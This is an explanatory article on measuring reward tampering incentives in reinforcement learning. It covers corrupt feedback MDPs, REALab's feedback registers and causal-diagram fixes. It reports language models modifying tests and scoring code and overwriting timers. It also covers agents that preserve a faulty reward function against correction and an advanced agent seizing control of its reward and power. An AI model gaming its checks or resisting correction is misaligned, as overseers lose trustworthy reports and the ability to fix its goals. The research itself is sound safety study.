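# Measuring reward tampering incentives in reinforcement learning agents

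## Rewards, feedback and how an agent can interfere with them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase later rewards. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and video games, robot controllers and, more recently, large language models that write code.

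Reinforcement learning trains a system using a score. If the system can reach the machinery that produces, stores or carries the score, it may be able to raise the score by interfering with that machinery, without doing the task. This is called reward tampering. A system that has never tampered can still have an incentive to, because it may not yet be capable of tampering or may not have discovered how. Researchers would like to find the incentive before any tampering occurs, which requires a way to define and measure it.

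### An assistant that learns from ratings

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an automated personal assistant, meant to be useful to its user, to explain the problem. The assistant is the agent, and everything outside it, including the user, is the environment. The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment, including which windows are open, what the user has read and the user's mood. At each time step the agent chooses an action, such as moving the mouse cursor or sending a line of text to an application. The environment then enters a new state and the agent receives a reward, for instance a satisfaction score that the user enters on a form.

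A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. Learning consists of changing the policy so as to increase the return, which is the total of the rewards to come. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, write the return as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a score of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. With γ at 0 the agent is myopic, meaning that only the very next reward counts. The setting matters for tampering because interference often takes time to pay. An assistant with γ close to 1 can gain by spending a week making its user easier to please. A myopic assistant gains only from interference that raises the next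 score.

The standard formal model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future, so that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next.

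### The assumption of secure feedback

The MDP does not model an agent that alters its own reward. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it happens inside the same physical body, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". Kumar and colleagues call this the secure feedback assumption, meaning that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward.

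In a video game or a simulated maze, an agent usually cannot interfere with its reward, because the code that computes the score sits outside the simulated world and no move inside that world can reach it. Robotics laboratories approximate this separation by keeping the machines that calculate rewards away from the robot. Training on data collected beforehand also reduces the opportunity to interfere, but Kumar and colleagues expect practical systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which would give agents that opportunity again.

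The person who fills in the form is part of the environment the assistant acts on all day, so the assistant has no such separation. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that steers its user towards addictive games. This makes the user's preferences easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy, so the ratings go up, although the user might not have endorsed the change beforehand.

The evidence on how much software influences people is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite experimental evidence that recommendation algorithms can significantly change how much users say they enjoy films and jokes. They also note that most large experiments on political polarisation found that recommendations had only a mild effect, with results in both directions. The finding on films and jokes is more relevant to reward tampering, since a stated rating is what a learning assistant would receive.

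When an agent can influence its feedback, two uses of the word "reward" need to be distinguished. One is evaluation, a measure of how well a policy performs the intended task. The other is feedback, the information from which the agent learns. In a simulator, a single number can serve as both. For the assistant, the evaluation is the user's satisfaction judged by the preferences the user held before any manipulation, and whoever sets the task defines it. The feedback is whatever the agent's designer decides to supply, such as ratings, demonstrations of what the user would do, or advice about the long-run value of an action. The agent cannot change the evaluation, because it is a definition. But if a designer implements that definition on a computer and sends the output to the agent, that output is as open to influence as any other feedback.

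### Tampering and gaming

Feedback can also mislead when nobody has interfered with it. In the best-known case, researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the in-game score as its reward (retold in Dharna, Lu and colleagues, *AI Finds A Way*, 2026). The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. This is reward gaming, because the scoring rule described racing poorly and nothing altered the score before it reached the agent.

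Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player execute arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a capable agent could use it to maximise the score directly. The agent is hypothetical, but one that did this would be tampering, because its reward would no longer come from the scoring rule, however well that rule described good play.

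*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) stresses that the two failures need different fixes. Gaming requires a better specification of the task, while tampering requires keeping the agent from controlling its reward signal. The Mario bug would remain even with a perfect scoring rule, and the boat would stay in the lagoon even if its score counter were fully protected.

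Researchers use these terms inconsistently. "Wireheading", an older name for tampering, comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) groups wireheading with reward tampering, and puts "reward hacking", "reward gaming" and "specification gaming" in a separate group. Africa and Ting count wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses "reward hacking" for any way a model cheats on a task. A reported figure for reward hacking may therefore include both tampering and gaming.

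Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into interference with the reward function and interference with its inputs. The reward function is usually a program that turns information about the world into a number. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer would tamper with the function if it wrote its own update that always gave the maximum reward. A self-driving car would tamper with the inputs if it found a bug in its GPS receiver that made it appear to be at its destination, and stopped driving. The reward function would be unchanged, but it would calculate the reward from a false position.

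There is no sharp line between input tampering and gaming, and Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a special kind of gaming in which false input fools the reward function. In one borderline case, human judges watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and decided whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it. Africa and Ting list this as reward hacking, as distinct from wireheading. Yet it closely resembles an agent putting a picture in front of a camera, which Everitt and colleagues say most people would call input tampering. Whether such a case counts as tampering depends on which camera views the designer meant to allow, and usually nobody has written that down.

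### The corrupt feedback MDP

Kumar and colleagues formalise the assistant's situation as a corrupt feedback MDP, or CFMDP. This is an ordinary MDP, whose reward function r describes the intended task, with a set of possible queries, a set of possible feedback values and a corruption function c added. One time step runs as follows.

1. In state S the agent takes an action A and submits a query K, which is a question to the feedback provider. The query may concern the action just taken or a hypothetical one.
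2. The feedback provider produces the true feedback, D = δ(S, K). The function δ (delta) is the feedback function.
3. The environment moves to a new state S′, which depends on S and A.
4. The agent receives the observed feedback, D̃ = c(S′, K, D).
5. The true reward r(S, A) counts towards the true return, by which the designers judge the agent. The agent never sees it.

The definition of the CFMDP does not include δ because the agent's designer chooses it, whereas the environment fixes the corruption function c. A designer who wants ordinary reinforcement learning sets K equal to A and δ equal to r, so that the true feedback is the true reward for the action taken. If c then leaves every value unchanged, the secure feedback assumption holds and the CFMDP behaves as a plain MDP.

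In this invented example, c does change the value. A user sits down to finish a tax return and rates the assistant out of 10. By the user's initial preferences, help with the tax return deserves a 7, and the user reports a 7. Opening an addictive game deserves a 2 by the same preferences, but after an hour of play the user reports a 9. The corruption in the game's rating, which is the difference between true and observed feedback, is 7 points. An agent that learns from the observed values will come to favour the game, and its true return will be 2 instead of 7.

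The action A is not an input to c. It affects the observed feedback through the new state S′, here a user absorbed in a game, which is how the model represents tampering. The model represents lasting damage in the same way. Kumar and colleagues argue that altering the feedback function is equivalent to altering its output at every later step, provided the agent observes the same values either way. Interference with the function's inputs fits the model less well, because the CFMDP assumes that those inputs are uncorrupted, but Kumar and colleagues say that an extension could represent it.

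*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) observes that a standard algorithm in a CFMDP treats the corrupted feedback as its reward and may optimise it with complete success. The agent then maximises δ as corrupted by c, rather than the δ that the designer supplied. People often respond to cases like this by saying that the agent merely maximised the reward function it was given. In a post announcing the work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues replied that this usually assumes the wrong framing, and the formalism makes their reply precise.

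*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defined the corrupt reward MDP. The CFMDP extends it by replacing rewards with feedback of any kind, adding queries, and separating the designer of the task from the designer of the agent. It also narrows the meaning of "corruption". In the 2017 model, the boat race counts as corruption because the score differs from what the designers wanted. Kumar and colleagues assume that the feedback function describes the task accurately, so as to isolate tampering. If corruption means only a difference between D and D̃, the boat race has none, because the agent received the score as the game computed it, and the problem shows up only in a poor true return.

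The 2017 paper also shows that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Regret here is a policy's shortfall in true reward against the best policy in hindsight. In the paper's example, a household robot receives full reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot cannot tell from its rewards alone whether the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes is false. An experimenter who wants to measure corruption therefore needs access to the true feedback, which the robot lacks. Simulations can provide this access, and Kumar and colleagues built one in which a movable object stores the feedback value.

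### Ability, incentive and act

Uesato and colleagues say that whether an agent tampers depends on both its capability and its incentives. An agent can tamper if some available course of action would change its observed feedback and it has the skill to find and carry out that course. This ability depends largely on the agent's environment. Kumar and colleagues note that accidental tampering is harder to avoid when a task requires conversation with the supervisor who gives the feedback than when it involves only inanimate objects. The size of the actions also matters, because an agent that issues high-level instructions to other software may set off a long sequence of interference with a single choice.

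An agent has a tampering incentive when its objective or learning algorithm favours tampering, and researchers have formally derived such incentives from both. The assistant in the tax example has one because its learning rule credits the game with a 9. If the user instead scored every proposal before the assistant acted on it, the game would earn its 2. The assistant would still be able to open the game and distort later ratings, but the proposal to open it would gain nothing from that distortion. Conversely, an assistant with the original learning rule in a sealed simulator would have an incentive to tamper but no means of doing so.

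Tampering is an act, distinct from the incentive behind it, and corrupted feedback is weak evidence of that incentive. Kumar and colleagues mention an assistant that magnifies the user's screen. This makes parts of the feedback survey harder to notice, so the user's answers may change, whether or not anything in the assistant's training favoured that result. Clean feedback is also weak evidence that the incentive is absent, because an agent with a strong incentive may not have discovered that it could tamper.

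That last possibility has become less hypothetical. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues wrote that current reinforcement learning agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. By June 2025 METR was reporting that the newest language models, when working on programming and research tasks, modified the tests or the scoring code to get higher scores, often successfully. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites further work in which agents disabled checks in the code and falsified intermediate metrics. These reports show that agents can tamper and sometimes do, but they provide less evidence about incentive because, as METR notes in a footnote, the models received no reward for their scores on its evaluations. METR takes the cheating as a sign that cheating had earned reward during training, which METR could not observe.

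## Deriving the incentive from the agent's objective

METR observed cheating and had to infer the training rewards behind it. Theorists can instead assume that the agent maximises a known objective, usually the expected total of its observed rewards, and work out whether tampering would raise that total. This method needs no trained agent, so it can reveal an incentive long before any agent is able to act on it. Its weakness is that the agent may not maximise the assumed objective.

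Everitt and colleagues describe the incentive as an instrumental goal, a means of obtaining reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward.

### Following the arrows

Everitt and colleagues look for instrumental goals with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows connect three kinds of node. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes for the rewards, whose expected sum the agent maximises, and round chance nodes for everything else, such as the state of the environment. A solid arrow means that one variable may affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision node shows what information the agent has when it chooses.

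Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if a directed path, one that follows every arrow forwards, runs from a decision through that variable to a utility node. In the personal assistant example, the decision to open the addictive game has an arrow to the user's state of mind, which has an arrow to the rating, so changing the user's state of mind can be an instrumental goal. Having the user rate each proposal before the assistant acts on it removes the path to that proposal's rating.

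Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a gridworld, a simple simulated world made of square tiles. The agent can push rocks and diamonds around, and its intended task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. Its observed reward at each step is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

where each θ (theta) is either +1 or −1. These two reward parameters sit on tiles inside the world, and stepping on a tile flips its value. A user occupies another tile. When the agent passes the user, the parameters go to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. They start out the wrong way round, so the agent initially earns reward for rocks. The designers assume that the agent will not walk around the user and will not step on the parameter tiles.

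In the diagram, one path runs from the agent's action through the position of the rocks and diamonds to the reward, and the designers want the agent to earn its reward that way. Another path runs from the action through the reward parameters to the reward, so tampering may be an instrumental goal. It is one in this world, because an agent that perfectly maximises observed reward sets both parameters to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

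The analyst has to specify which part of the environment implements the reward function and which influences on it the designers allow, because an ordinary MDP does not mark the second path as tampering. Flipping the parameter tiles would be good play if they were another part of the puzzle.

### Removing the path

One remedy is to change the objective so that the path disappears. In current-reward-function optimisation, the agent scores future states with its current reward function, even if it expects that function to have changed by then. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for programs that can rewrite their own code. If Θ_t stands for the reward parameters at time t, an ordinary agent planning at time k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps, and the modified agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). The agent cannot alter Θ_k, because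 those values were set before it acted. Flipping a parameter tile changes later parameters, which no longer appear in the sum.

An indirect path can remain because the later parameters will still guide the agent's later actions. An agent that accounts for this has a reason to preserve its current reward function. In the gridworld, the agent starts with a reward for rocks and predicts that passing the user would make it collect diamonds instead, which would score poorly under its current reward function. It therefore avoids both the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks. This prevents a mistake in the reward function from being corrected, although the agent has not inflated its reward. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) raises a similar worry that an AI system might ignore or manipulate shutdown instructions to keep pursuing a misspecified goal.

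Everitt and colleagues remove the indirect path by having the agent plan as if its present reward function would also govern all its later actions. That assumption is false, but it leaves the agent no reason to change or preserve the later parameters. In the gridworld, such an agent neither avoids the user nor uses the parameter tiles, and it gathers diamonds as intended. However, it also will not protect its reward function from accidental changes.

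Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, say the advantage of such a design principle is that designers don't have to guess which agents are safe. This holds only if the diagram's arrows are correct. For example, the guarantee depends on the reward function affecting the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could inspect the reward function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

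Current-reward-function optimisation does not prevent input tampering either. In a second gridworld, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own observations, and the reward function counts the diamonds it observes. The path now runs from the action through the observation to the reward, and scoring future observations with the current reward function does not remove it. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead, which works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

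### From a yes or no to a quantity

A missing path in the graph rules out an instrumental goal, but a path shows only that one is possible. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the path through the parameters would still exist, but the agent would gain nothing by changing them. The graph also doesn't show how large a gain would be.

A measure of size compares two optimal returns:

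tampering incentive = best achievable observed return with the tampering route open − best achievable observed return with it closed

The difference is never negative, because opening a route adds options without removing any. It is measured in observed return because the agent is assumed to maximise that return. The true return may well fall as the difference grows.

A simplified version of the first gridworld has one diamond and two rocks in reach, with room for all of them in the goal area. The figures here count only the reward per step once everything is in place. With every route open, the agent flips the diamond parameter to +1, avoids the user and earns 3 per step. If it has to pass the user and cannot touch the tiles, it can do no better than deliver the diamond alone, for 1 per step. The tampering incentive is the difference, 2 per step. If the analyst blocks only the tiles, the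 agent can still walk around the user and earn 2 per step from the rocks, so access to the tiles adds only 1 per step. The measured incentive therefore depends on which routes the analyst counts as tampering.

Finding the best achievable return is practical only in small problems. Some later experiments use tasks simple enough that we can calculate how much a trained agent would gain by tampering. If the task is a single decision, this calculation takes only a few lines of algebra.

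### How much corruption makes tampering pay

Uesato and colleagues work out the single-decision case in their Proposition A1. The agent learns from approval feedback, in which a supervisor's score for an action already accounts for its long-term consequences, so the agent can choose myopically. They model corruption as a fixed amount added to all feedback in a given state, as if the agent had pressed a button that raises every score.

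Let a* be the action with the highest true approval in state s, and let a′ be some other action. One possible next state, s′, adds an amount L to the feedback, and all other states add nothing. If f(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to s′, the expected observed approval of an action is

Q(s, a) = δ(s, a) + f(s′ | s, a) × L

Subtracting the value for a* from the value for a′ gives

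Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a*) = DL − [δ(s, a*) − δ(s, a′)]

Here D is how much likelier a′ is than a* to reach the corrupting state. (Uesato and colleagues reuse the letter, which stands for the true feedback in the CFMDP.) The square brackets contain the true approval that the agent gives up by choosing a′. The tampering action therefore looks better when

L > [δ(s, a*) − δ(s, a′)] / D

Suppose the best action deserves an approval of 8 and reaches the corrupting state 10 percent of the time by accident, while the tampering action deserves a 7 and reaches it 30 percent of the time. The loss in true approval is 1 and D is 0.2, so the agent's objective favors tampering when L is above 5.

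| Corruption L | Observed approval, best action | Observed approval, tampering action | Gain from having the tampering action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 0.2 |

The last column gives the value difference when the route is closed by removing the tampering action. Switching off the corruption instead would give a misleading answer. At L = 4, the best observed approval would drop from 8.4 to 8, which suggests an incentive of 0.4 even though the agent was already choosing the best action. The 0.4 comes from corruption that the best action causes by accident.

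Reliability matters as much as size. For the same loss of 1, if tampering always causes corruption that would never happen by accident (D = 1), it is worthwhile once L exceeds 1. If tampering adds only one percentage point to the chance of corruption, it is worthwhile only when L exceeds 100. Duration also matters if the agent is not myopic. If the agent learned from ordinary rewards with a discount factor of 0.9, and the corruption stayed in place forever, each point of corruption would count ten times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). For the same one-off loss, the threshold would fall from 5 to 0.5.

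Uesato and colleagues choose the corrupting state and the value of L themselves, so they prove only that some harmful corruption function exists wherever another action leads to different next states from the best one. Whether a given environment contains corruption that large is an empirical question. For instance, if a rating form accepts nothing above 10, tampering could add at most 3 points to an action that deserves a 7, which is too little to make tampering worthwhile in this example.

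### Agents that have to infer what reward means

In these calculations, the analyst knows where the reward comes from. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an advanced agent that has to learn the source of its reward from its observations. They argue that such an agent would intervene in how the reward is provided.

The argument starts from an ambiguity about the agent's goal. Suppose that the personal assistant has received high ratings whenever its user was satisfied. Its goal could be to satisfy the user, with the ratings only reflecting that satisfaction, or it could be to receive high ratings. Both hypotheses fit all the past data, because satisfaction and high ratings have always occurred together. The assistant can test them by, for example, entering a 10 on the form itself while the user is unhappy. If it receives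 the 10 as reward, that is evidence that its goal is to receive high ratings. The designers cannot prevent this by sending better data, because whatever they send reaches the agent as reward, and no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal is to receive reward.

The conclusion rests on six assumptions. The agent must generate hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does. It must rationally weigh the benefits of learning against the drawbacks, and it must not have a strong built-in bias towards the explanation that its designers intended. It must give up little by running the experiment, whichever explanation is true. It must have some way to gain control of its reward, which is more plausible for an agent with internet access than for one that can only move chess pieces. Finally, an advanced agent must be likely to beat weaker opponents, such as people trying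 to stop it, whenever winning is possible.

The last two assumptions turn a small incentive into a large danger. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had already argued in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain arbitrary power to intervene in its reward. An agent that controls its reward can always use more resources to make that control a little more secure. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford article about the 2022 paper, predicts that the agent will outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

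Designers have the best chance of breaking the assumption about bias. In an approach that Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent treats the user's preferences as a fixed unknown and everything the user says or does as evidence about them. Tampering with the evidence would then only make the agent worse informed. But someone has to specify in advance how the evidence relates to the preferences. Everitt and colleagues note that one proposed specification, which treats the user as approximately rational, does not cover data that the agent has tampered with. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar failure in approximate versions of this approach. They also discuss myopia, imitation learning and risk aversion as possible solutions, and have concerns about each.

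### Whether trained agents pursue reward

This derivation assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning need not produce such an agent. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. An agent can collect a lot of reward in training without meeting this definition, because completing the task in training usually earns reward.

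Turner argues that when a neural network receives reward, the learning algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the computations for recognising, grasping and binning rubbish. Later the robot comes to understand that the button causes these updates, and considers pressing it. It predicts that doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. Because it evaluates this plan with the motives it already has, it should leave the button alone.

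Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner replies that they require the agent to explore far more than a real agent would, including actions that would destroy it. A person who never tries a drug does not become addicted to it, however rewarding it would be. Turner also argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly pursue other things.

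A note added in 2023 restricts the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from experience without learning a model of the world. Turner also considers an agent that hits the button by chance early in training, which would make it more likely to hit the button again. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what it does. An experiment that puts a reward register in the same room as an untrained agent lets the agent reach it from the start, so the essay gives no reason to expect that agent to leave the register alone.

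In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a capable policy that selects actions for their expected reward will tend to outscore one that tries to complete the task, so training should favour it over time. The two would score equally only if the reward matched task completion perfectly, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a system trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will score highest. Steve Byrnes replied that a slightly higher score does not guarantee that training will produce that policy, because other features of the training process can favour a different one and a capable agent may avoid experiences that would change its motives. Byrnes would have weakened Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily".

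Which picture is more accurate depends largely on how often the agent encounters situations during training where reward doesn't match success at the task. If it almost never does, Turner's robot is a reasonable picture. Christiano's picture is more plausible for a language model trained on programming tasks with tests it can pass by cheating, because the model can repeatedly earn reward for doing so.

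Turner's follow-up post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, defends the main claim but gives up one argument for it. The 2022 essay assumed that an agent would form other motives before it had any concept of reward. Language models learn the concept from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not produce one spontaneously. The post cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, and classifies nearly all cheating seen so far as gaming. A commenter raised a harder case, in which a model told to make a function run faster overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another commenter regarded the timer as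 an input to the reward function, which would make this input tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definitions.

An agent that does not optimise for reward may still interfere with it. In Turner's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change its values. The same reasoning leads the agent in the gridworld to avoid the user. An agent with this motive might block or guard the button without ever inflating its score, so a value difference calculated from observed return would not reveal the motive.

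An algorithm's objective also cannot be inferred from its feedback function alone, because the update rule can create or remove an incentive. Uesato and colleagues trained two versions of one algorithm on the same feedback function. The versions differed only in whether they included one correction term, yet they converged to different solutions.

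## Comparing what was written to a feedback register with what was read

If the feedback function alone does not determine what an algorithm favours, an experimenter can train an agent with the algorithm and record what happens to its feedback. Kumar and colleagues built REALab for this purpose, as a platform for simulated three-dimensional worlds in which physical objects within the agent's reach store its feedback. The tasks are otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning tasks in which the agent controls an avatar, sees the world from the avatar's point of view and collects apples within a time limit.

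### A simulator with no reward channel

In most simulators, the agent receives its reward directly from the program that runs the world. In REALab, the agent can get feedback only by reading objects in the simulated world, which obey the same physics as everything else there.

The main component of REALab is the register, one or more objects that store a value as a physical property. Software can write to a register by arranging the objects to represent a value, and read it by measuring them. A feedback provider acts as the supervisor. It works out the true feedback and writes it to the feedback register, which the agent then reads. To ask about a particular action, the agent writes its question to a query register, which the feedback provider reads. REALab also has meters, which measure something about the world and are read-only.

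These permissions apply only to software. The agent's program has no instruction for writing to the feedback register, but its avatar can still change the stored value by walking up to the objects and pushing or throwing them. Rohin Shah gives an everyday equivalent in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the work, in which the personal assistant saves its user's ratings to a file and later trains on them. The file corresponds to the register, and the assistant tampers if it rewrites the file to show maximal satisfaction.

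### The two-block register

The experiments by Uesato and colleagues use a register made of two blocks, a base block and an offset block. Reading the register returns the distance between them. Writing to it moves only the offset block, which the simulator places at the right distance from the base block's original position without checking whether the base block is still there.

For example, suppose the two blocks are on a line, with the base block starting at position 0. The feedback provider writes a 3, so the offset block goes to position 3. If neither block moves after that, the agent reads 3.

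Suppose instead that the avatar pushes the offset block 4 units further out, to position 7, before the agent reads it. The agent reads 7. At the next step the provider writes a 2, and the simulator corrects the error by putting the offset block at position 2, so the agent reads 2.

Now suppose the avatar pushes the base block 4 units the other way, to position −4. The offset block is still at 3, so the agent again reads 7. But when the provider writes a 2, the simulator places the offset block at position 2, measured from where the base block used to be, and the agent reads 6. Every later reading will also be 4 too high unless the base block moves again.

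| Step | Value written | Value read after a push to the offset block at step 2 | Gap | Value read after a push to the base block at step 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

In general, let p be the distance the offset block has moved outwards since the last write, and q the distance the base block has moved in the same direction since the start. The reading is then

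value read = value written + p − q

Each write resets p to zero and leaves q unchanged. Pushing the base block towards the offset block makes q positive, which lowers the feedback.

Pushing the offset block is therefore like altering a single message, while pushing the base block is like altering the feedback function, because it changes every later message too. An agent that plans ahead gains far more from pushing the base block. With a discount factor of 0.9 and plenty of time left, a lasting error of 4 adds close to 40 to the return, whereas a single push of the offset block adds 4. A myopic agent gains 4 from either push.

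The damage to the base block lasts only until the end of the episode (one complete run of the task), when the simulator resets everything. Shah considers this significantly different from many realistic cases, where nobody could restore the feedback once an agent had tampered with it. An agent in REALab can tamper thousands of times in training and still start each episode with a working register, whereas an assistant that rewrote its own reward code might do so only once.

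### The gap at a single step

The write-read discrepancy at one time step is the value the agent reads minus the value the feedback provider wrote. In the notation of the corrupt feedback MDP, it is

c(S′, K, D) − D

where D is the true feedback, K the query, S′ the state after the agent has acted, and c the corruption function. A positive gap means that the agent received a higher value than the provider wrote.

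In REALab, the steps of the formal model become physical events. The agent acts and submits its query, the provider writes D to the register, the simulator advances the world, and the agent reads what the register now holds. The function c represents the effect of the simulated physics on the blocks between the write and the read, together with any displacement left over from earlier steps.

An experimenter can measure the effect of the corruption function without writing it down. Everitt and colleagues noted in their 2017 paper that a corrupt reward problem can be specified equally well by giving the true and observed rewards, which leaves the corruption function implicit in the difference between them. In REALab, an experimenter needs only a record of both values. The software that writes to the register supplies the true reward, which the agent never sees.

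If the agent leaves the register alone, the gap between the value written and the value read is zero, apart from small variations due to noise in the physics simulation. If the agent interferes, the gap can depend on the value written. Moving the base block adds the same amount to every value. But if the avatar pushed the offset block against a wall 15 units from the base block, the reading would be 15 whether the provider had written a 2 or a 9, and it would carry no information about the action. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs assume corruption adds a fixed amount in each state, and that this assumption does not strictly hold in REALab.

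### From single steps to whole episodes

An episode produces one gap for every step, so an experimenter who wants to compare agents has to summarise them. The simplest summary is the sum of the signed gaps, which equals the total feedback the agent observed minus the total the provider wrote. If the feedback is the ordinary reward, this sum is the amount by which the agent's observed return exceeds its true return, so it is the closest of the summaries described here to what a reward-maximising agent would gain from interference. However, positive and negative gaps cancel in the sum. Averaging the absolute gaps prevents this but no longer distinguishes an agent that inflates its feedback from one that clumsily lowers it. The largest gap in an episode reveals a severe disturbance even if it was brief, and the share of episodes in which that gap exceeds a threshold measures how often such disturbances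 occur.

These summaries can rank the same behaviour in different orders, as three invented episodes of 100 steps each show.

| What happens | Total signed gap | Average absolute gap | Largest absolute gap | Above 10.0 at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One push to the offset block: +12 for one step | 12 | 0.12 | 12 | Yes |
| One push to the base block at the start: +9 throughout | 900 | 9 | 9 | No |
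| Two pushes to the base block: +8 for 50 steps, then −8 for 50 | 0 | 8 | 8 | No |

Researchers who train agents to respect safety limits face a similar choice. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes limits on the expected total cost, limits on the probability that the total exceeds a threshold, and limits that must hold at every step. A limit on the total suits an electric car, which has to keep its total energy use below what the battery holds. For feedback, an experimenter can use the total to measure how much an agent gained, or a per-step limit to check whether the register was ever seriously disturbed.

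Uesato and colleagues classify an episode as one in which tampering occurred if the difference between true and observed feedback exceeds 10.0 at any point. They report the percentage of such episodes over 5,000 episodes, with the trained agent held fixed. Their wording doesn't make clear whether an episode counts only when observed feedback is above true feedback by that much, or also when it is below.

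### What the threshold discards

A threshold filters out the physics noise and stops a few enormous gaps from dominating an average. Such gaps do occur. Uesato and colleagues mention that returns for their standard reinforcement learning agents were roughly 300 times the usual scale. For agents like these, a somewhat lower or higher threshold would probably have marked mostly the same episodes.

Marking episodes by a threshold loses information. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a set of guidelines for cancer researchers who study biological markers, warns that cutting a continuous measurement into categories discards information, that the loss is greatest with only two categories, and that results can vary with the cutoff. Uesato and colleagues do not report how their percentages would change at other thresholds. Their percentage would count an episode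 with a gap of 11 for one step the same as an episode with a gap of 1,000 throughout.

Smaller gaps are not counted, and the threshold of 10.0 is high for these tasks. In the main task, Unlock Door, a small apple is worth 1 and a large apple, the most valuable object, is worth 10, so a gap must exceed the value of a large apple to count. The large apple is behind a door that opens when the avatar stands on a sensor. Collecting it ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small apples first.

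A gap well below that can change the best strategy. Suppose an agent learning from ordinary rewards has pushed the base block and now reads a reward that is 4 too high at every step. Collecting the large apple adds 10 but ends the episode, so the agent stops receiving the extra 4 per step. Ignoring discounting, three more steps add 12. The agent's observed return is therefore higher if it leaves the large apple until time has almost run out, and it may then fail to collect it at all. The threshold would never flag this episode.

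The mismatch is probably greater for agents that learn from approval. In these experiments, approval is the estimated long-term value of the queried action minus the average value of all actions available in that state. One small movement of an avatar will rarely change the long-term value by close to 10, so the differences between actions are fractions of a point. By the calculation for a single decision, a gap of 1 or 2 could then make tampering the better choice.

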